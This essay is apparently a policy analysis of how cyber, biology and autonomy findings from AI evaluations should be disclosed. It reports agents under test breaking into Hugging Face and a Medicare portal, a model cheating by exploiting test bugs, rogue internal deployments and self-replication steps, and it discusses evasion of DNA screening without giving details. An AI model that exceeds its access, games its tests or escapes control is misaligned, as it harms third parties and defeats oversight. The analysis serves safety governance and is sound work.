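Screening software recognised nearly all the original proteins but performed much worse on the altered ones. According to *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025), one tool flagged about 23% of the altered proteins before the update. Afterwards, the tools detected 72% on average and nearly all of the most hazardous designs. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that about 3% still escaped. The 72% and the 3% are compatible if the 3% refers only to the designs most likely to work. That reading fits *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), which claims that the patches greatly improved detection of this group.

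Around July 2024, the team presented the flaw and the fix to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 companies and other organisations in ten countries. Most of the firms that make the screening tools had issued upgrades. Microsoft describes the patches as adopted globally, but Ticong notes that some DNA vendors don't screen orders at all.

### What the update left open

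The main limitation of the 2025 study is that the team worked only on computers. Nobody made the altered proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University said that producing enough of a working toxin from an AI design takes expertise, equipment, time and money. He still thought society should take the risk seriously before AI makes this easier.

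Later evidence was mostly reassuring. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites a laboratory study that used harmless proteins. The study suggested that existing design tools may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and get past the updated screening.

Their own study tested whether four updated tools could still recognise altered proteins whose DNA had been cut into short pieces. It used 5,505 dangerous sequences and 1,036 harmless ones. Two tools did well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one raised too many false alarms, but different versions of both gave better results.

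This is good evidence that the fix is fairly robust, but several of the researchers work for companies that make or use the tools. They also tested only altered proteins that at least three of the four tools had caught when whole, so the test could not reveal much about designs that had escaped detection from the start.

The update may also be less lasting than an ordinary software patch, which usually removes a bug for good. Screening still looks for resemblance to known proteins, though the updated software can detect fainter resemblance. Wittmann and colleagues warn that this approach will fail if AI tools learn to design working proteins that hardly resemble natural ones. Developers have started on software that would predict what an unfamiliar sequence does, but none is ready for use. James Diggans of Twist, who worked on the project, therefore wants someone to repeat this kind of test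 every six months.

### Deciding what to publish

The team spent much longer deciding what to publish than fixing the flaw. By Wittmann's account, the first patch took at most two weeks and the first version of the paper took a month, but the argument over what to put in it lasted between a year and a half and nearly two years. Some experts the team consulted wanted full disclosure so that people could build defences, while others thought nothing should be shared because the possible harm was too great.

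A preprint in December 2024 left out much of the detail. When the team submitted the paper to *Science*, reviewers asked for some of the withheld information. The team then arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, to control access to the sensitive material.

For each item, the team considered how much it would help someone who already had the public design tools. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS described three tiers:

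- the altered protein sequences
- the same sequences, with a record of which ones the screening software caught
- the code that produced them

Researchers who want access must give their identity, institution and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a ban on passing the material on. IBBIS explains its rejections, and applicants can challenge them. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. The material can be released if the risk declines, and another organisation can take over the scheme if IBBIS can't continue.

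*Science* accepted the arrangement and published the paper in October 2025, with much information that the preprint had lacked. Microsoft believes that no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access before. In 2012, the plan to share the H5N1 details with selected scientists failed because no system existed for doing so. IBBIS now provides a working example of such a system.

The scheme has no fixed date for releasing the material, so outsiders can't hold anyone to a deadline, as they can with a software flaw. It also depends on the committee recognising a dishonest applicant, since a signed agreement won't stop someone who intends to cause harm. But it gives other scientists a way to check the work. Alexanian said that protein designers who had signed a set of safety commitments found the paper, which had concrete data, more convincing than earlier warnings, many of which had little.

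### Gaps in the checkpoint

One large advantage of a screening update over a patch for a popular program is that only the companies that make DNA have to change anything for it to protect the public. The patch may have to reach millions of machines before it protects their owners.

That advantage disappears if DNA companies screen badly. According to Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI*, most screening is voluntary, and standards differ between companies. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a test in which 36 of 38 providers shipped genetic material from a dangerous virus to a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory. The 36 included 12 of the 13 consortium members tested. The virus was known, so better detection of AI-altered proteins would not have solved the problem. As with the patch gap, a defence can exist but fail because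 people don't use it properly.

*Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the EU have proposed guidance or laws on screening. A 2024 American framework steered research funding towards DNA companies that screen. A US Senate bill introduced in 2026, S. 3741, would make screening compulsory and add enforcement.

Biology has had more time to close such gaps because attacks are so rare. Diggans told reporters that the number of people who had tried to order malicious proteins was "close to zero", whereas attackers test software defences all the time. But hardly anyone with real malicious intent has tested DNA screening, so the low number of bad orders doesn't show that companies would catch one.

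### How long medicines take

If a pathogen gets past every checkpoint, the remaining fix, such as a vaccine, has to work in people. The vaccine developed fastest so far was for COVID-19. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The previous record was about four years, for mumps.

Designing a COVID-19 vaccine took very little of that time. Moderna settled on its design within two days of the sequence's publication and gave the first trial dose in mid-March. Most of the remaining months went to trials of the vaccine's safety and effectiveness. A software maker can test a patch on spare machines and withdraw it if it fails, but nobody can remove a vaccine from people who have already received it. Scientists had also spent years studying related viruses and developing the technology, so a vaccine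 for a less familiar pathogen would probably take longer.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to cut the time it takes to develop a vaccine to 100 days. That would be a large improvement, but it would still leave people unprotected for more than three months. By the hundredth day after scientists published the COVID-19 sequence, the disease had killed more than 150,000 people, counting only confirmed deaths. By the day Britain authorised a vaccine, that had risen to about 1.5 million.

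Distribution adds another delay, because a vaccine has to be made, kept cold and injected. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorisations of Covid-19 vaccines, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

For some diseases, money and urgency haven't been enough to produce a vaccine. Scientists identified HIV in 1983, and more than forty years later there is still no vaccine for it. Drugs can now control the infection, but the first came in 1987 and highly effective combinations didn't arrive until the mid-1990s. If an evaluation revealed how to make a pathogen harder to treat, nobody could say in advance whether a countermeasure would take closer to one year or forty.

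Secrecy also makes countermeasures harder to develop, because the people developing them need to know about the threat. CEPI faces this problem with its planned Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a shared platform of data and tools. CEPI proposes giving full access only to close partners who have signed legal agreements, which is similar to what IBBIS does with the Paraphrase data.

### Where the rule breaks

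The claim that software can be patched and biology cannot is fair only for the final target, where even a slow software patch usually arrives sooner than a vaccine and works on every machine that installs it. At the level of the model, the options are nearly the same in both fields and depend on whether the developer still controls the weights. At the checkpoint, the first patch in biology took two weeks, which matches the average patch time for the severe open-source flaws that Anthropic reported.

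The table applies this to findings that an evaluation might produce.

| Finding | Where someone can fix it | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in an open-source program | The program, then each installed copy | About two weeks for a severe bug if the maintainers get to it, then often more than a month for installation |
| Flaw built into a chip | Usually the next generation of hardware | Years, until owners replace their devices |
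| Prompt that gets weapons advice from a hosted model | The model | Possibly the same day, though another prompt may work |
| The same ability in a model with published weights | Only a checkpoint or the final target | Existing copies keep the ability |
| Way of getting a dangerous order past DNA screening | The screening software | About two weeks for a first patch and ten months for a tested one, in the only detailed case |
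| Change that makes a pathogen resist vaccines | A new vaccine | 326 days at best so far, and possibly never |

On the cyber side, the clearest exceptions are flaws in hardware and in devices that are hard to update. Bugs in neglected projects can also be exceptions. An evaluator may report such a bug through the usual channels, but if the only maintainer has stopped answering, a patch is possible but unlikely. The dashboard suggests this problem is common, since more than a quarter of Anthropic's reports had received no acknowledgement.

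In biology, the exceptions are weaknesses in human-made safeguards. SecureBio, for example, disclosed a method of evading certain DNA screening systems after testing a variant of GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluators could send the details to the makers of the screening software and agree on a date for publishing more. They could not have done this if the test had revealed a way to make a virus more deadly.

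## Which norm fits agentic and autonomy assessments

A single test of an AI agent that works for hours with real tools can produce very different findings. The agent might exploit a bug that a software maker can patch, help design a dangerous protein, and then do something nobody asked it to do. Unrequested behaviour falls outside both cybersecurity and biology. Fixing it means changing the agent or the limits around it, and the company that has to do this is often the one running the test.

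### Who could fix what an agent reveals

The easiest case is an agent attacking a simulated network, where software security's disclosure norm covers most of what evaluators find. The evaluators built the network, so nobody outside has to repair it, and they learn mainly how far the agent got and how often. Companies with similar networks need the success rate to decide how quickly to install updates. If the agent finds an unknown flaw in real software, the evaluators report it to the software's maker as they would any other bug.

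Biological work involves more people. An agent might choose a DNA sequence with design software, order the DNA, and write instructions for a laboratory robot or a person at a bench. The software's developer can restrict access, the DNA company can improve its screening, and a laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers can check their requests. Each needs to know about a weakness in its own step. If the agent works out how to make a pathogen harder to treat, none of them can do much, and the people who most need to know are the few who could develop a new treatment.

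An autonomy assessment may test a model on long software tasks, AI research, or parts of self-replication, such as obtaining money and computers. The developer can respond to the results by guarding the model's weights, monitoring its agents more closely, or removing their permissions. Companies that rent out computing power could make it harder for an agent to open an account. Other developers need to know the results because their own models may soon have the same abilities, and governments need to know them because an autonomous model could cause harm without a malicious user.

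Neither the cyber norm of coordinated disclosure nor the biological norm of secrecy suits an autonomy result. Under coordinated disclosure, an outside finder puts pressure on the maker, but here the finder is often the maker or works under an agreement with it. The biological argument for secrecy depends on attackers who could use the information, and a score on long software tasks gives them very little. There are other reasons to limit disclosure, since publishing results might lead competitors to work faster on agents, and publishing tasks might teach future models to recognise a test.

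### What METR publishes

METR's best-known autonomy result is the time horizon, the task length at which an agent would probably succeed half the time. METR calculates it by estimating how long skilled people need for each task and fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the figure measures task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent can work alone for two hours.

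METR publishes the scores, the raw data and the code for analysing them, but keeps most of the tasks private. According to *Think Fast* (2026), a study that uses some of these tasks, METR's main collection has 189 tasks in 78 families, and METR has released 11 families. These include building a basic website and a simple capture-the-flag exercise. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes how METR labels each task's privacy, partly by whether the problem or its solution is already online. The labels suggest that METR mainly wants to keep answers out of training data, which justifies hiding a task but not the method or the score.

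METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable. Waiting for release makes sense when disclosing misuse evaluations, since outsiders need access to a model to misuse it, but it suits autonomy evaluations poorly. A developer may run agents inside the company for months before any release, and an agent could first escape control there.

METR's Frontier Risk Report deals with this problem by assessing companies at intervals, whether or not they are releasing anything. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between mid-February and mid-March 2026. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. METR published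 the report in May, a week after the companies saw a draft, and they had no right to approve it. METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The public therefore learned much more about the industry as a whole than about which company had the biggest problem.

A separate assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the method matters so much for these tests. The model often cheated, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment instead of solving the task. METR (2026) reported what happened to the time horizon under different ways of counting:

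| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of the estimates robust. Had it published only one, readers' impression of the model would have depended heavily on which one it chose.

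METR still judged that the model would not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR changed no conclusions because of the review, but told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

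Somebody also has to guard whatever is withheld. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May other attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security (METR, 2026). An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, which counts against sending it every sensitive detail by default.

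### The UK institute and agentic biology

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports on cyber, biology and autonomy together in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), its first public analysis of two years of testing.

AISI is fairly open about cyber and autonomy. It has published a paper on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. It has also published the method for RepliBench, the benchmark it uses for self-replication. In the third quarter of 2025, the leading models were best at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new computers and keep their access. AISI says that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try. Separating the steps lets a cloud company see which of its defences matter without giving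 anyone a working replicator.

AISI publishes biology results, but some of the evidence is internal. It found that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit from models when novices had to carry out such work. The results are compatible, since a good protocol doesn't guarantee good laboratory technique. But AISI also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Outsiders would need details of those studies to work out why Hong and colleagues saw so little effect.

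Biology has not yet developed a new reporting norm for models that use tools. Published agentic benchmarks in the field mostly involve ordinary research. BixBench, for instance, has an agent analyse real biological data by writing and running code. Both BixBench and LABBench2 are public. Tests more closely related to weapons stay private, as they do for chatbots, and SecureBio likewise withheld the method a variant of GPT-5.6 Sol used to evade DNA screening.

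### Christiano's case for sharing

People at METR, which began as a project called ARC Evals, have long feared that publishing autonomy results will speed up AI development. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped start the project, encouraged it to publish more. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he argued that sharing information about what models and agents can do reduces AI risk on balance, even if it attracts investment. His argument covered test tasks, results and some details of how the agents worked.

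Christiano's main reason for favoring publication was that people take too few precautions when they underestimate a model. A developer decides how much to spend on security by considering what a thief could do with the model, and governments respond to demonstrated capabilities. Even a cautious developer may wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. Christiano thought that companies building AI already had a good sense of what it could do, so publication would mostly inform everyone else. He estimated that the benefits would be five to ten times the harm from accelerating AI development, but called this a wild guess.

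He also argued that faster progress now partly slows progress later. He guessed that if improving agents today brought AI forward by a day, later progress would be delayed by half a day because people would already have made the easy improvements. He valued a day of safety research at about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful, so on these numbers the half day regained would make up for the day lost. But he considered anything from zero to 0.9 days plausible, and at zero nothing would offset the loss.

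Christiano also believed that language model agents were unusually safe because they work in steps that people can follow. Habryka, a commenter, objected that developers would increasingly train agents on whole tasks, which would make their reasoning harder to follow, though he still favoured sharing information about capabilities. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol supports Habryka's objection, since Christiano had hoped that agents would become very useful before they seriously gamed their goals. Another commenter pointed out that the case for sharing results does not depend on agents being unusually safe, and Christiano agreed that his other arguments were probably more important.

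Other commenters raised problems that a disclosure norm has to address. Developers might compete for the highest score on a dangerous test, so one reader suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all models. This would show how far AI had come without ranking companies, but nobody could tell which model needed stronger safeguards. Another reader distinguished between testing something that users would soon try anyway and building a better agent than they would have built. This distinction is useful for elicitation methods, because a method that greatly improves an agent may itself advance the technology. One commenter proposed reconsidering the policy if sharing ever led to a much stronger model.

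Christiano's estimates are too rough to settle the matter. His argument about slower progress later is weaker now that companies invest so heavily in agents, but his argument about underestimating models holds up better.

### Two incidents and who heard about them

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, announcing on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems and that it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company did not know whose agent it was.

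Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack when it contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation. OpenAI acknowledged this publicly on 21 July. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that executives at other AI companies asked for more information, and that OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. By 29 July, OpenAI (2026) had disclosed that the security company CrowdStrike was checking its account of the incident, and that METR and Redwood Research were assessing how the models had behaved.

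Hugging Face followed its first notice with a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, which included findings about customers' content, and on 30 July it corrected what it had said about other organisations' roles. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, thinks the company was right to limit the first notice to what it knew at the time. That seems a good model for an urgent warning, since customers can start protecting themselves before anyone understands the whole incident.

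OpenAI presented its findings at a security conference on 5 August and published a 37-page report on 26 August, 41 days after Hugging Face's first notice. METR and Redwood published 91 pages the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR takes no payment for risk assessments, which eases concern about financial influence, but OpenAI still chose that period for a review of its own conduct.

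That restriction mattered because some of the most important events, including two warnings, came before the period that METR and Redwood examined. OpenAI disclosed in its report that an internal team had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet, and that an alert in June had not stopped the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also disclosed that agents had accessed other third parties' systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

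In June 2026, agents also gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An incident like this concerns a government and potentially patients, although access to a portal doesn't by itself mean that an agent saw anyone's records. Australian privacy law requires organisations to tell people about a data breach that is likely to cause them serious harm, and the organisation holding the data can't assess that harm until it knows about the access. A developer that discovers such access first therefore needs to tell the system's owner immediately, even if its own investigation will take weeks.

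Software disclosure deadlines don't fit this duty, because when an agent has entered a system, the system's owner needs to act the same day. The developer can still withhold details of an unpatched flaw from the public. A public explanation can reasonably take longer. OpenAI took 41 days, which would seem less reasonable if Hugging Face had not already published so much.

### A coordinator for dangerous capabilities

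If OpenAI had wanted to warn outsiders in late May, before it knew of any victim, it would have been unclear whom to tell. In 2024, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposed a central coordinator, which would have given OpenAI somewhere to report.

The proposal uses the term "finders" for those who report a capability, including developers, contracted evaluators such as METR, government testers and independent researchers. Who the defenders are depends on the danger. For a weapons capability, they might be a health agency and DNA companies. For an agent that escapes control, the developer would respond first under the proposal, by containing or retiring the model. A cloud provider could also shut down an AI system that was spreading like a computer worm.

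The proposal borrows two practices from software security: telling defenders before the public, and using a coordinator when a finder doesn't know whom to contact. It also recommends that developers publish instructions for outside researchers who want to report a capability, much as software companies do for bugs. Finally, it calls for a common method for judging urgency, modelled on one organisations use to decide how quickly to deal with a software flaw.

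*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* lists the lack of reporting deadlines as a gap in current practice, but these are deadlines for telling the government, and the paper does not adopt one for telling the public. Without a public date, outsiders can't see whether the defenders have done anything. That may be unavoidable for a pathogen, but it is harder to defend for an autonomy result, where public pressure on the developer could be one of the main benefits of disclosure.

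The defenders' task differs between fields. In the proposal's cyber example, the government uses the new model itself to find and fix weaknesses. In the biological example, someone improves a public tool for designing organisms, and the government can only follow its progress and gradually develop countermeasures. Autonomy differs from both because the defence depends on the developer keeping control of the model. According to the 2024 proposal, no agency is clearly responsible for this risk.

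Confidentiality agreements are a more immediate obstacle. METR is the kind of finder the proposal describes, but under its agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could have blocked METR from publishing some of its conclusions. A reporting system would need to give finders a legal right to tell the coordinator regardless of such agreements. The proposal was meant to build on a US executive order that required developers to report some test results to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

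Even a well-designed coordinator might have made no difference in May. OpenAI's staff would first have had to recognise what they observed as a dangerous capability, and an internal alert had already failed to stop the test. But an outside recipient would have had no evaluation to finish, so it might have taken the warning more seriously.

### Three rules for a mixed report

Developers already combine cyber and autonomy assessments in one document. OpenAI summarises GPT-5.6's cyber abilities and its greater tendency to go beyond what users intend, and assesses whether the models could themselves improve AI. A developer has to decide which disclosure norm such a report should follow.

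The most cautious rule applies the strictest part's norm to the whole assessment, so a sensitive biological section would restrict everything else. Under a second rule, each part could follow the norms of its own field. A third rule sorts each finding, regardless of field, by whether a fix exists, who can apply it, how likely someone else is to rediscover the finding, and the worst outcome if it spreads. These criteria are a simplified version of the factors that Shevlane and Dafoe use for scientific publications.

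An invented example is an assessment of one agent before its release. On a simulated network, the agent succeeds in six of ten attempts, and it finds a previously unknown flaw in a real backup program. In the biological part, it scores 40% on planning laboratory work, discovers a way past one company's DNA screening software, and identifies a change that would make a pathogen resist its only treatment. In the autonomy part, it has a time horizon of 20 hours and completes two of five stages of self-replication. During one run, it also enters another company's server. The evaluators use the same instructions throughout, and these instructions greatly improve the agent's results.

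| Finding | Strictest part governs | Each part follows its field | Sort by properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six successes in ten attacks | Withhold | Publish | Publish |
| Flaw in the backup program | Tell the maker, with no public date | Tell the maker, publish at the deadline | Tell the maker, publish at the deadline |
| 40% on laboratory planning | Withhold | Publish without the sensitive tasks | Publish without the sensitive tasks |
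| Way past DNA screening | Tell the software's maker, with no public date | Tell the software's maker, with no public date | Tell the software's maker, publish a summary after an update |
| Change that defeats a treatment | Tell a few specialists | Tell a few specialists | Tell a few specialists |
| Time horizon and replication stages | Withhold | No established rule | Publish |
| Entry into another company's server | Tell the owner, with no public account | No established rule | Tell the owner at once, publish an account later |
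| Instructions that improved the agent | Withhold | The fields conflict | Share with vetted evaluators and defenders |

All three rules protect the most dangerous biological finding. They differ mainly on the autonomy results and on findings that someone can fix.

Applying the strictest norm to the whole report is simple, and it stops details in the cyber section from revealing something in the biological one. But it would hide the time horizon because of an unrelated pathogen, and users of the backup program would lose the benefit of a public deadline. A developer that disliked scrutiny could also add a sensitive biological test to every assessment to justify withholding the whole report.

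Following each field's customs avoids that and would be easy to adopt now, since software already has disclosure deadlines and the Frontier Model Forum has tiers for biology. But it treats the screening weakness as a biological secret, even though a company can fix it much as it would fix any other software flaw. It also doesn't resolve what to do with the shared instructions, which a cyber team might publish to make its result repeatable, helping others get more out of the agent in biology. The autonomy part has no customs to follow, so the developer would do whatever it preferred.

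Sorting by properties handles these cases better, but requires far more judgement. Suppose a report contains 50 hazardous details and reviewers have a 2% chance of wrongly clearing each one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. Reviewers who consider each detail alone will also miss combinations that are dangerous even though each part is harmless. The chance of rediscovery is hard to estimate for flaws, let alone for autonomy. Before release, nobody outside the developer can repeat the test, so a withheld time horizon would stay secret. But this also makes publication more valuable, because outsiders have no other way to learn about the agent.

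The sorting rule also fails if the developer applies it alone, since the developer gains from exaggerating the danger of an embarrassing result. An outside reviewer could check the decisions, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest for biological redactions. None of the four properties covers harm that has already happened to someone, so the rule needs a separate requirement to tell the server's owner about the incident immediately, without waiting for that review.

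A developer could report ordinary software bugs through the usual channels, keep methods for making pathogens more dangerous private by default, and carefully sort only the findings that fit neither type. Someone would then need to read the combined report before release to catch details that are hazardous only together.
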